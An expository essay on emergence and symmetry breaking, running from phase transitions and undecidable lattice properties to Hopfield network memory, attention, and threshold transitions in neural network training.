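Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, add that no experiment could establish a true discontinuity, because that would require infinitely precise control of the temperature or field. In a sample with 10²³ particles, the rounding is usually too narrow to detect. Computer simulations have far fewer particles, so the rounding is easy to see. Researchers routinely infer how an infinite system would behave from how the rounding changes with system size.

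Lavis and colleagues also reject the idea that a finite system has a phase transition whenever its infinite counterpart has one, because then even four spins in a square would have one. They want a standard for when a system is large enough, and they stress that observations at one size can never settle whether it is.

Fraser points out that symmetry breaking is harder to explain without infinity than a steep curve is. With no outside field, the average magnetization of a finite magnet is exactly zero at every temperature and size, because the up and down states are equally probable. The infinite magnet has a magnetization of 0.96 or −0.96 at T = 0.5, and zero does not approximate either value. Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, says this conflicts with Earman's principle that an effect is not physically genuine if it disappears when we remove an idealization.

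Fraser's first answer is that the average is the wrong thing to look at, because it combines periods when the magnet is up with periods when it is down, and each of these can outlast any experiment. People observe a magnet sitting in one hump, and the infinite model describes that hump very well.

His second answer, which he takes from Landsman, is that real surroundings are never perfectly symmetric. In the mean-field magnet at T = 0.5, an outside field a millionth as strong as the pull of a fully aligned magnet leaves 1,000 spins almost equally likely to point up or down. With ten million spins, the same field makes the favored direction about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as probable as the opposite one. Strictly speaking, this is explicit breaking, but the field is so weak that people would normally leave it out of the description.

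The finite account seems better for the magnet because it predicts how wide the rounded transition is and how long the magnet keeps its direction before it flips. The infinite model sets the width to zero and the time to infinity. Batterman also argues from the renormalization group, a method for explaining why very different materials behave alike near a transition, and the magnet's flipping does not address that argument. But both sides accept that the change gets steeper as the system grows, which researchers can measure.

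### A checklist for other systems

Many systems change quickly when someone turns a dial, and most of them are not breaking a symmetry. Even a true phase transition need not break one. Water boils without doing so, because liquid and vapor both look the same in every direction. Someone who claims that a neural network, or anything else, becomes different in the way Anderson described should be able to answer four questions:

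1. **Which symmetry breaks?** There must be a change that leaves the rules as they were, as reversing every spin does for the magnet. If the rules or the surroundings already favor the outcome, the breaking is explicit.
2. **What is the order parameter?** It should be zero in the symmetric state and nonzero afterward. Researchers need to measure it in individual cases, because an average over many cases can hide the effect, as it does in a mixture of left-handed and right-handed sugar.
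3. **What is the control parameter?** This is the quantity that drives the change, and there should be some value of it at which the symmetric state becomes unstable.
4. **Does the change sharpen with size?** Researchers have to repeat the measurement on systems of several sizes and check that the transition becomes narrower. A graph of test scores against the size of a language model cannot show this by itself, because size is already serving as the control parameter.

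## Whether reconstruction fails in practice or in principle

Anderson doubted that anyone could rebuild the world from its fundamental laws, but his readers disagree about why. On the weak reading, facts about a large system follow from facts about its parts, but the derivation is too hard for people to find or carry out. On the strong reading, the higher-level facts do not follow, so even unlimited intelligence and computing power would not be enough. Ellis takes this distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the two cases weak and strong emergence.

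### The case for the weak reading

Luu and Meißner argue from nuclear physics in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by gluons. Physicists can write the theory of quarks and gluons in one line, but they can rarely solve it for a nucleus. Instead, they use an effective theory whose variables are protons, neutrons and lighter particles called pions. The symmetries of the quarks restrict the form of the effective theory's equations, and physicists measure the remaining constants or calculate them from the quark theory.

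Older cases show how the levels fit together. In the 1930s Werner Heisenberg and colleagues described how low-energy light scatters off light, using a theory that contained only light. In 1951 physicists did the full calculation, including electrons, and got matching results at low energies. Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, treated the decay as four particles meeting at a point. It worked very well at low energies but broke down at energies around 100 GeV. The later theory explains this breakdown with a heavy particle, the W boson, that passes between the four. Physicists can detect its effect only at energies comparable to its mass, about 80 GeV.

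Luu and Meißner conclude that everything an effective theory predicts can in principle be deduced from the level below, although nobody can yet do this for nuclei and perhaps nobody will for a long time. They read Anderson as agreeing, because he never denied that the deduction was possible in principle. They think strong emergence has no more scientific merit than astrology, because it makes no predictions that an experiment could refute. They expect supposed cases of it to disappear, as the mystery of the rainbow did once people understood how water bends light. Such successes are good evidence that more will follow, but they cannot prove that every higher-level fact can be derived from the level below.

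### The case for the strong reading

Drossel (2019), in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics*, replies that nobody can test the belief in complete reduction either. Calculating how the quantum state of only 1,000 particles changes over time would take more information than the universe contains. She calls a reduction complete only if the microscopic theory implies the result without extra assumptions, and she argues that solid-state physics never meets this standard. For example, physicists who calculate the vibrations of a crystal begin by giving each atomic nucleus a definite position, although quantum mechanics allows a nucleus to be in a combination of positions. She also quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett on Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage. As far as he knew, nobody had come close to deriving it without assumptions that people would hardly make unless they already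 knew the answer.

Drossel denies that she is arguing from ignorance. Quantum mechanics implies that large objects should end up in combinations of different locations, but people always find them in one place. She considers this a logical conflict that more computing power could not remove. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, avoid the conflict, but she rejects them because she thinks they give up on describing a single objective history. Either way, the problem does not carry over to neural networks, because their lower-level rules are ordinary arithmetic, which leaves no doubt about what happens at each step.

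Ellis bases his argument about solids on symmetry. Let m be the microscopic laws, S a shift in position, and C a method of coarse-graining that produces the macroscopic theory M = C(m). The laws are the same everywhere, so S(m) = m. If C treats all positions alike, shifting before coarse-graining gives the same result as shifting afterward:

S(M) = S(C(m)) = C(S(m)) = C(m) = M

The macroscopic theory must then be the same everywhere too, but a crystal varies from point to point. Physicists get the right answer by adding the crystal's lattice to the microscopic equations, and Ellis points out that they know about the lattice only from the higher level.

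The algebra is correct, but it covers only the laws, not the state of the system. The mean-field magnet also has symmetric rules, yet below its transition it ends up magnetized up or down. Ellis himself classes crystal formation as weak emergence, because it happens when atoms settle into a low-energy state. If the microscopic laws can produce the lattice, physicists who add it by hand are only skipping a step.

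Ellis's argument about biology relies on history. The Arctic cod lives in water that regularly falls below 0°C and survives by making antifreeze proteins. Physics permits an enormous number of possible proteins, and natural selection in cold water favored these. Ellis argues that survival and function are not concepts in physics, and that the early state of the world did not determine the outcome because random events intervened, such as mutations caused by cosmic rays. Critics have objected that the positions and momenta of all the particles must still determine everything that happens. He answers that quantum randomness and chaos rule this out, and that tracing every particle would record what happened without explaining why.

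Randomness does little to support the strong reading, because it limits prediction at every level. A biologist who knew all about natural selection could not have predicted the cod's proteins either. The argument about tracing particles is better, but it concerns explanation, and someone who holds the weak reading can accept it.

### A magnet that runs programs

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) considered Anderson's examples largely speculative and looked for a mathematical proof to strengthen his claim. Unlike Luu and Meißner, they read him as claiming that the laws of infinitely large systems cannot be derived even in principle.

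They used the Ising lattice, a square grid of spins that each have the value 0 or 1 and interact only with their nearest neighbors. Its energy is

H = Σ c_xy s_x s_y + Σ M_x s_x

where s_x is the spin at site x, c_xy is the strength of the interaction between neighbors x and y, and M_x is the outside field at x. The lattice is infinite, but it is also periodic, meaning that one finite block of interactions repeats forever, so a short list describes all of them. Gu and colleagues asked about the ground state, the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy. Their argument has four steps:

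1. **Make energy do logic.** Suppose two spins have the energy s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂. This is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so in the ground state the second spin copies the first. Larger blocks of spins can perform other logical operations, and together such blocks can form any logic circuit.
2. **Lay out a computation in space.** A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at each time step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Gu and colleagues tile the plane with blocks so that each row of blocks works out the next time step. An outside field sets the first row, and the ground state is then a picture of the automaton's entire history.
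3. **Choose an automaton that can run any program.** Some very simple ones can, including one called Rule 110. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Such a question is called undecidable. The ground states of these lattices contain the answers, so no algorithm can work out all of them.
4. **Make the answer show up in bulk.** In many automata, the proportion of cells equal to 1, averaged over the whole history, depends on the result of the program. Gu and colleagues replace the blocks that copy cells with large "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 1s if the copied cell is 1 and with 0s if it is 0. These blocks dominate the magnetization, here the proportion of spins equal to 1. Anyone who could always calculate the magnetization could therefore answer an undecidable question about the program.

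It follows that no algorithm can calculate the magnetization of every such lattice from its interactions. The same method works for other bulk properties, such as the correlations between spins. In *More is Different…Sometimes*, the philosopher Humphreys (2015) cautions that the argument is not a formal proof and that its missing details make its treatment of the infinite limit hard to assess. He still thinks the argument supports Anderson.

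The result covers a whole family of lattices, many of which are easy to solve, just as it is easy to see that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. But Gu and colleagues also conclude that, for at least one lattice, the value of the magnetization cannot be proved. Otherwise, a computer could find the value for any lattice by checking all possible proofs one by one.

Even for that lattice, the interactions and the first row determine every spin in the ground state. Humphreys notes that "deducible" can mean either that one statement is true whenever another is, or that a proof leads from one to the other. These meanings differ for the lattice, because its parts determine a magnetization that no proof can establish. Drossel and Ellis make the stronger claim that the microscopic laws do not fully determine the outcome. The theorem does not support that claim, and Humphreys treats the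 theorem as mainly a result about weak emergence.

### What is left in a finite system

The theorem fails for any finite lattice, because a computer could in principle check every arrangement of its spins. For the lattices in the proof, it could work much faster, because each row determines the next and the computer can fill in the rows one by one. As *Infinity Really is Different* (2008), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, objected, the argument needs an infinite system, not just a larger one.

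Gu and colleagues expected this objection and agreed that finite systems are generally computable. They replied that scientists need infinite systems to understand real ones, because ideas such as the phase transition apply only in the infinite limit. Butterfield's account of steepening curves in finite magnets casts doubt on this claim. Gu and colleagues added that a supercomputer able to simulate a complex system would not make us understand it. That may well be true, but their theorem is about what an algorithm can compute, not understanding.

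In finite systems, the obstacle to reconstruction is the amount of computation. In *The Quantum and Classical Complexity of Translationally Invariant Tiling and Hamiltonian Problems*, Gottesman and Irani (2009) asked whether an N-by-N floor can be covered with colored tiles, given fixed rules about which colors may be neighbors and a specified color in the corners. For an infinite floor, the problem is undecidable. For a finite one, a computer can try every arrangement, but even two colors on a 10-by-10 floor give about 10³⁰ of them. Gottesman and Irani proved that for some sets of rules, no method can solve the problem in time bounded by a fixed power of N unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

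The rules in their proof never change, and the only input is the size of the floor. Some tiles form a binary counter that gives the floor's width, and others encode a computation that takes that number as input. A larger floor can therefore pose a different problem under the same rules.

Approximate answers can be much easier to find. *Translationally Invariant Constraint Optimization Problems*, a 2022 paper on a related tiling problem, assigns a penalty to each badly matched pair of tiles and studies the lowest possible total. Finding that total exactly, or even extremely closely, is very hard. But one can cut the floor into small squares and solve each separately, which leaves errors only along the seams. With squares ten tiles wide, about a tenth of all neighboring pairs lie across a seam, and wider squares reduce this further. The average penalty per tile can therefore be approximated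 even when the exact total is too hard to compute.

Extrapolating from small systems to large ones is also risky. Cubitt and Lucia (2018), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, describe chains of quantum particles in which the gap between the two lowest energy levels stays steady as the chain grows, then vanishes at a length that no algorithm can compute in general. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) cautions physicists who simulate larger and larger systems against assuming that the trend will continue, but acknowledges that its models are highly artificial. These results show that extrapolation is not guaranteed to work in general, but they give little reason to expect such a sudden change in an ordinary material or a neural network.

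### Simulating, predicting and understanding a network

A trained network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length, so anyone who has the weights can calculate its output exactly. A language model that uses a billion weights for each token needs roughly two billion multiplications and additions per token, which a modern chip can do easily. For single outputs, reconstruction from the parts therefore succeeds in practice as well as in principle. In a sense, it also succeeds for training, because a developer can compute the finished weights by running the training procedure, but the developer still has to test the network to find out what it can do.

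All of this is simulation, carrying out the lower-level rules step by step for a particular case. Prediction means getting the answer with less work, or for many cases at once. Suppose a model can add three-digit numbers. A researcher could run all 810,000 pairs. Nobody could run all of the roughly 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, although the weights fix the model's answer to every one. As with the tiles, the average is easier to find than the exact result. A random sample of 10,000 sums would give the model's score to within about one percentage point, but it would probably miss an error that occurs once in a billion sums. To show that the model never makes a certain mistake, a researcher would need an argument that covers all the sums together.

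A system with no shortcut at the lower level may still have one at a higher level. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such cases among the 256 simplest cellular automata. One, Rule 146, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and gave each group the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. Three steps of Rule 146 correspond to one step of a much simpler rule for the groups, in which a group stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1. Long runs of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and one can predict when they will disappear without following the small-scale pattern.

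Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 automata, though many of these coarse-grainings are less useful than the one for Rule 146. Rule 146 may or may not have a shortcut at the level of single cells. Rule 110 is the only automaton that they knew to have no such shortcut, and the simple rule they found for it captures only the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start. Their work shows that a higher-level shortcut can exist where a lower-level one does not, but not that it will predict anything we want to know.

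Understanding a result requires knowing what in the system produces it, well enough to say how the result would differ if the system were different. A complete table of the model's three-digit sums would predict all of those answers without explaining them, and it would not help with four-digit sums. If researchers found an internal quantity that acts as the carried digit, they could trace a wrong answer to it, work out which other sums should fail, and change the quantity to check. Understanding is also possible without detailed prediction. Ellis quotes a later remark by Anderson about a scientist who studies convection, the churning of a heated fluid. The scientist knows the equations "to a gnat's eyelash" and cannot predict the details of the flow, but still hopes to understand its overall behavior.

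For a network, a shorter derivation would be an effective theory that groups its activations and passes Carroll and Parola's test. Nobody has a general method for finding such groupings, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not say whether their 16 failures were due to limited computing power or to "something deeper", and researchers who fail to find a grouping in a network face the same uncertainty.

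## Hopfield networks: memory as a collective property

Physicists have found such a grouping for one kind of neural network and worked out its theory in detail. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), John Hopfield, a solid-state physicist who had moved into biology, asked whether many simple neurons might be able to compute just because they interact, much as many atoms can become magnetic. His paper is the first full case of Anderson's style of argument in a neural network. He starts from simple units with known rules and finds a property, memory, that no unit has by itself.

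A computer finds a stored item by its address, and a slightly wrong address leads to the wrong item. Hopfield wanted a memory that could find an item from part of its content. His example was a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Such a memory should complete the reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", even with the name misspelled as "Vannier".

### The debt to spin glasses

An ordinary magnet would make a poor memory because it has only two stable states, up and down. Spin glasses have many more. They are typically alloys, such as gold containing a little iron. Some pairs of spins in them have lower energy when they point the same way, and other pairs when they point opposite ways. Suppose the pairs A–B and B–C have lower energy when aligned, but A–C has lower energy when opposed. Every arrangement of the three spins then leaves at least one pair in its higher-energy state.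 A spin glass contains a huge number of such conflicts, so it has a great many arrangements whose energy no single flip can lower, and it freezes into one of them as it cools.

Philip Anderson and Sam Edwards published an early theory of spin glasses in 1975. In *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, Berloff and Laussy quote Hopfield crediting his knowledge of spin glasses to "a lifetime of interaction with Philip Anderson". Hopfield and Anderson had both worked at Princeton and Bell Laboratories. Hopfield's 1982 paper does not cite Philip Anderson. It cites Scott Kirkpatrick and David Sherrington for the many stable states of spin glasses, and the J. A. Anderson in its references is a different researcher who worked on associative memory.

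Hopfield showed how to set the interactions so that the stable states, which nobody chooses in an alloy, are patterns someone wants to store. Others had already developed parts of the idea. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* credits Pastur and Figotin with studying the same model in 1977 as a simplified spin glass, and Shun-Ichi Amari had described similar memory networks in the early 1970s. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, argues that Hopfield's advance was to combine these ideas by treating recall as a physical system moving toward lower energy.

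### Storing and recalling a pattern

A Hopfield network has N units, and the state s_i of each unit is +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but ±1 makes the algebra simpler.) Every unit connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions, so w_ij = w_ji. To store a set of patterns, each a list of N values ξ_i = ±1, one sets the weights to

w_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where the sum runs over the stored patterns and w_ii = 0. Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they have different values. No single weight contains a readable copy of any pattern.

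To recall a pattern, one sets the units to a damaged version of it and then updates them one at a time in random order. The field on unit i is h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, summed over the other units. The unit becomes +1 if its field is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if it is zero. Recall ends when no unit would change.

Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

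This energy never rises. Suppose unit i changes from s_i to s_i′. Only the terms that contain this unit change. Each of its connections appears twice in the sum, once as w_ij and once as w_ji, and because the two are equal they cancel the factor of ½. The energy therefore changes by

ΔE = −(s_i′ − s_i)h_i

A unit flips only if its field h_i has the opposite sign to its current state. If the field is positive, the unit goes from −1 to +1 and the energy changes by −2h_i. If the field is negative, the unit goes from +1 to −1 and the energy changes by +2h_i. Both changes are negative, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has only 2^N states, the flipping must eventually stop.

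For example, let four units store the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between two units is then +¼ if their values in the pattern match and −¼ if they differ. Flipping the first unit gives the damaged state (−1, −1, 1, −1). The field on the first unit is

h₁ = (−¼)(−1) + (¼)(1) + (−¼)(−1) = +¾

so this unit returns to +1. The other three units have fields of −¼, +¼ and −¼, which match their current states, so they stay put whatever the order of updates. In the damaged state, three of the six pairs contribute −¼ to the energy and three contribute +¼, for a total of 0. In the restored state, all six contribute −¼, for a total of −1.5. The energy has fallen by 1.5, which is twice the field of ¾, as the formula requires.

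If two units start out wrong, the order of updates determines whether the network returns to the pattern or ends up at its negative, (−1, 1, −1, 1), which has the same energy.

Dehghani points out two limits of the proof. If all the units update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever. The network always settles when units update one at a time, but it may settle into a state that was never stored.

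### One variable in place of many units

The variable that replaces the single units is the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern:

m = (1/N) Σ ξ_i s_i

The overlap is 1 if every unit matches the pattern, about 0 for an unrelated state and −1 for the pattern's negative. In the example it rises from ½ to 1. Each stored pattern has its own overlap m, and the energy is −(N/2) Σ m² plus a constant, where the sum runs over the stored patterns.

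With only one stored pattern, the network is equivalent to the mean-field magnet, as Bialek (2024) observes in *Moving boundaries*. If we relabel each unit so that +1 means "agrees with the pattern", all the weights become equal and the overlap becomes the magnetization. Random errors in the updates act as a temperature T, and the overlap obeys the magnet's equation m = tanh(m/T). Recall therefore works only below T = 1.

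The overlap gives the number of wrong units but not which ones they are. When a large network stores only a few patterns, which units are wrong hardly matters. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, rewrite the update rule so that a unit's next state depends on the rest of the network only through the overlaps. Two damaged copies of a pattern with the same overlaps will therefore recover in much the same way, even if different units are wrong. Once the overlaps are known, the states of individual units add little to a prediction of recall, so the rules for the overlaps form an effective theory of recall.

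Dehghani simulated a network of 400 units that stored 18 random patterns. Flipping 28 percent of the units in one pattern reduced its overlap with the original to 0.44, and the network then restored every unit.

### Why too many patterns ruin recall

Stored patterns interfere with one another. When a network of N units is in one stored pattern, its overlap with any other random pattern is typically about 1/√N, positive or negative. Each overlap adds slight noise to the field on every unit. If the network stores p patterns, the noise has a variance of about p/N, while the correct pattern contributes a signal of size 1. The ratio α = p/N, called the load, is therefore a second control parameter alongside temperature.

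Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units and estimated that recall breaks down at about 0.15 patterns per unit. With 100 units and 5 patterns, recall was nearly always exact. With 15 patterns, about half stayed within five errors of the original, and the rest drifted to quite different states.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from spin-glass theory to solve the model in the large-size limit, with the number of random patterns growing in proportion to the number of units. They found three phases and distinguished them by two order parameters, the overlap m and a measure q that Edwards and Anderson had introduced for spin glasses. The measure q is the square of each unit's time-averaged state, averaged over all the units. It is positive if the units have frozen, even when half of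 them are up and half down.

| Phase | Overlap m with a stored pattern | Freezing q |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Not 0 | Above 0 |
| Spin glass | 0 | Above 0 |

Without noise in the updates, the retrieval states have the lowest energy up to a load of about 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states have lower energy, but a network that starts near a stored pattern still settles near it, because high barriers separate the two kinds of state. Above 0.138, the retrieval states no longer exist. Just below this limit, the overlap is still 0.967, so only about 1.5 percent of the units are wrong. The overlap then drops abruptly to zero, whereas the magnetization of the mean-field magnet decreases continuously as the magnet warms.

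The failure is collective. A network of 10,000 units can store 1,300 random patterns and recall each with few errors. With another 200 added, it can no longer reliably recall any of the 1,500, including the original 1,300.

Feedback between errors explains the jump. If each unit responded to the interference independently, a load of 0.138 would produce errors in only about 0.4 percent of units. But each wrong unit weakens the signal and disturbs the fields on the others, which raises the figure to 1.5 percent. At a slightly higher load, errors multiply faster than the correct units can repair them. An overlap alone no longer describes the network in this regime, so Amit and colleagues also had to track q and the total strength of the interference.

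The storage limit depends on whether recall must be perfect. Amit and colleagues confirmed earlier proofs that a network of N units can recall patterns without errors only if it stores fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them. For 10,000 units this is about 540 patterns, compared with about 1,380 if a few errors are acceptable.

Even a lightly loaded network has false memories. One kind is a majority vote, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. This blend has an overlap of ½ with each of the three patterns. Its energy is −3N/8, higher than the −N/2 of a true memory, but it can still be stable. Moderate noise removes such blends while leaving the stored patterns stable.

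Bialek concludes that recall is emergent "in the same sense" as magnetism, and the model meets most of the conditions for Anderson's mechanism. It has order parameters and control parameters, and the transition sharpens as N grows. Reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged, so a network with random updates breaks this symmetry spontaneously when it settles into a pattern or its negative. In ordinary use, however, the damaged copy determines which pattern the network recalls. The ability to hold and repair a pattern is a collective property of the network, but the person who set the weights chose which patterns it stores.

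### Denser memories and attention

In 2016 Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov raised the capacity by changing the energy. The original energy depends on the square of each overlap. A higher power makes the best-matching pattern count for far more than the weak matches, so the network can tolerate more weak matches. With the nth power, the number of patterns a network can store grows roughly as N^(n−1). Dehghani's formula for error-free storage gives about 72 patterns for 1,000 units with the square, 24,000 with the cube and 4.8 million with the fourth power. In *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (2017), Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues proved that an exponential function makes the capacity grow exponentially with N, while the network can still repair almost as much damage as the original network could.

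Dehghani cautions that the simplest way to build these networks is to store every pattern explicitly, which adds parameters for each new pattern. The networks do not compress millions of patterns into the original set of weights.

A version with continuous values has a close link to the attention heads in language models. Its state x is a list of real numbers, and one update replaces x with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

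x_new = Σ a_μ ξ^μ, where a_μ = e^(β ξ^μ·x) / Σ_ν e^(β ξ^ν·x)

Here ξ^μ is the pattern with label μ, ξ^μ·x measures how well it matches the current state, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. If two patterns have match scores of 2 and 0, their weights in the average are 0.88 and 0.12 when β = 1. When β = 5, the first pattern's weight is above 0.9999, so a single update recovers that pattern almost completely.

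An attention head uses the same formula. It compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with similar lists for the tokens it can use, called keys, and then averages a third set of lists, called values. If the keys and values are identical, the head computes exactly one update of this Hopfield network. The "memories" are then tokens in the model's input rather than facts it learned in training.

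Dehghani lists several reasons why this does not make a whole language model a Hopfield network. The model learns separate formulas for queries, keys and values, so its values generally differ from its keys. It also contains many other components, and it passes its activations through a fixed series of different layers instead of repeating one update until nothing changes. The link is exact for one calculation inside the model, but it does not define an energy for the whole model.

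Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) applies Anderson's phrase to diffusion models, another member of this family. These models power image generators such as Midjourney and turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Krotov and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can be understood as a modern Hopfield network. As the training data grows, the network becomes more likely to settle on an invented picture than on a stored one. In the 1982 model, states that nobody had stored were errors, but an image generator is meant to produce them. The effect of more data fits Anderson's idea well because it changes what the network does as well as how much it holds.

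### Networks made of Hopfield networks

Agliari, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025) borrowed "more is different" for the subtitle of *Networks of Hebbian networks*. They asked whether several Hopfield networks could together do something that one cannot. The test task was to separate a blend of patterns into its components, as a listener might pick out the notes of a chord.

They took three networks that all store the same patterns and started each one in the same blend of three patterns, formed by majority vote. The usual weights within each network pull its units toward a stored pattern. The weights between networks have the opposite sign, which raises the energy if two networks settle on the same pattern. When this works, each network ends up in a different one of the three blended patterns.

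The method works only with the right amount of noise, which is set by the temperature. In simulations with 5,000 units per network, the three networks stayed stuck in the blend at a temperature of about 0.33, separated it at 0.5 and became disordered at 1. For some combinations of noise and coupling, nearly every trial succeeded. Agliari and colleagues expect the method to perform worse on structured patterns than on random ones, though they found that it can still work.

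Without the coupling, three networks that each moved at random from the blend to one of its component patterns would all pick different ones only two times in nine. The coupled system is a better analogue of Anderson's ladder than a bigger Hopfield network would be, since its parts are themselves complete networks. But the theory still describes it with the same overlaps, one for each pattern in each network, so its new ability doesn't require a new kind of variable. Its designers chose the repulsion between networks to produce that ability.

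### What a trained language model lacks

Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton for work that enables "machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the citation quoted in Princeton University's *John Hopfield Nobel press conference* (2024). In the 1980s, Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski developed Hopfield's model into the Boltzmann machine, which kept the energy function and symmetric weights but added units with no direct connection to the data. It also learned its weights from examples instead of taking them from a formula. Bialek, however, considers large language models "very far" from both systems.

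The proof that the energy never rises requires symmetric weights, and a language model has nothing like them. While the model processes a token, a unit in its fifth layer affects units in the sixth without being affected by them.

Hopfield tested how much the symmetry matters by removing one direction of every connection. His networks made more errors but still settled into stable states, and the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of only about √2. When he tried completely random, asymmetric weights in networks of 30 units, most runs ended in a stable state, though some cycled between states or wandered within a small region. A network can therefore have collective memory without symmetric weights, even though the proof no longer applies. But these networks still contained loops that let units correct each other repeatedly, and the layers of a language model have no such loops.

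The energy function lets theorists study the states where a network settles without tracking how it gets there. It also lets them use the standard formula for the probability of a state at temperature T, proportional to e^(−E/T), and apply the mathematics of magnets and spin glasses. A language model, by contrast, produces an output after a fixed number of steps, whether or not its activations have settled. It then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process, but no known energy function decreases from one token to the next. The loss decreases only during training.

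The storage formula matters most for finding a higher level of description. Because the weights are a known function of random, independent patterns, Amit and colleagues could average over all possible sets of patterns and get a few equations for a typical network. The patterns also define the overlaps, so they knew from the start which variables to use. Anderson's constructionist would not have this help. In a language model, gradient descent sets the weights using text full of correlations, and nobody has a list of patterns to compare the activations with.

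Even without such a list, a researcher could learn a lot about a small Hopfield network by starting it in random states and recording where it stops. When Hopfield did this with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85 percent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its negative. Another 10 percent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. This works because the network settles, so researchers need a different method to find the corresponding variables in a language model.

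## Symmetry breaking in neural network training

A formula sets the weights of a Hopfield network, but most networks learn theirs by gradient descent. Several groups of physicists have argued that this learning breaks symmetries much as a cooling magnet does. The clearest symmetry in a network is that the units within a layer are interchangeable.

### Units that start out identical

Consider a network with one input x, one output y and n hidden units, which lie in a layer between the two. Unit k receives x through a weight w_k and passes its activation on through a weight a_k:

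y = a₁φ(w₁x) + a₂φ(w₂x) + … + a_nφ(w_nx)

Exchanging the first two units, along with their weights, only swaps two terms of the sum, so the output stays the same for every x. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. Ten different units have 3,628,800 possible orders, so at least that many settings of the weights compute the same function.

Gradient descent also treats all units alike. For unit k, the slopes of the loss L are

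∂L/∂a_k = L′(y) φ(w_kx) and ∂L/∂w_k = L′(y) a_k φ′(w_kx) x

These formulas contain only x and y, which all the units share, and unit k's own weights. Two units that start with equal weights therefore receive equal updates, and their weights remain equal at every step.

Suppose two units, each of which outputs zero when its weighted input is negative, have to learn y = |x| from the examples x = 1 and x = −1. A unit with a positive weight can respond to x = 1, and a unit with a negative weight can respond to x = −1. If both units start with the same positive weight, neither responds to x = −1, so the output there stays at zero however long training lasts, and the pair does no better than one unit would.

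Developers avoid this by starting from random weights. Nothing in the training rule assigns a particular job to a particular unit, so which unit does what depends on chance, just as a chance fluctuation determines whether a magnet points up or down. But the fluctuation in the magnet is tiny, and it grows because the symmetric state is unstable. Typical random weights make the units quite different from the start, so the network never passes through the symmetric state. To find out whether training breaks the symmetry in the physicist's sense, one has to start with nearly identical units and see whether the small differences grow.

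### A sharp threshold with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show such growth. It multiplies its input by v and then by u, so its output is uvx, and it has to learn to multiply by a number s, the strength of the signal in the data. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the loss is

L = ½(s − uv)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²)

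Reversing the signs of both weights leaves the loss unchanged. For any given product uv, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal in size, and if s is positive they should also have the same sign. Setting u = v = w gives

L = ½s² + (λ − s)w² + ½w⁴

When s is less than λ, any nonzero w raises the loss, so the best network has w = 0 and ignores its input. When s is greater than λ, the loss is lowest at w = ±√(s − λ). With λ = 0.1, for example, a signal of s = 0.09 gives w = 0, s = 0.11 gives w = ±0.1, and s = 0.14 gives w = ±0.2. The weight w is the order parameter, and just past the threshold its magnitude grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as the magnetization of the mean-field magnet does.

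Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that this kind of transition occurs in linear networks with one hidden layer, where units pass on their weighted sums without applying φ. The threshold lies where weight decay equals the signal, whatever the number of parameters. For example, with one input and one output, a network with n hidden units outputs px, where p = u₁v₁ + … + u_nv_n. Since (u² + v²)/2 is never less than |uv|, the total penalty is at least λ|p|, and some choice of weights achieves that. The loss to minimize is therefore ½(s − p)² + λ|p|, which gives p = 0 up to s = λ and p = s − λ beyond it. This loss does not depend on n, so the transition has the same threshold and is no sharper with a million hidden units than with one.

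A network with only two weights can have a perfectly sharp transition, but a finite magnet cannot, because heat smooths its curve. Training without noise settles at a single lowest point of the loss L, and the position of that point can have a kink as a parameter varies. Adding noise with temperature τ would give the weights a probability proportional to e^(−L/τ) and round the threshold. In the magnet, the number of spins N multiplies everything in the corresponding exponent, so raising N has the same effect as lowering τ in the network, which is why the magnet's transition becomes sharp when N is very large.

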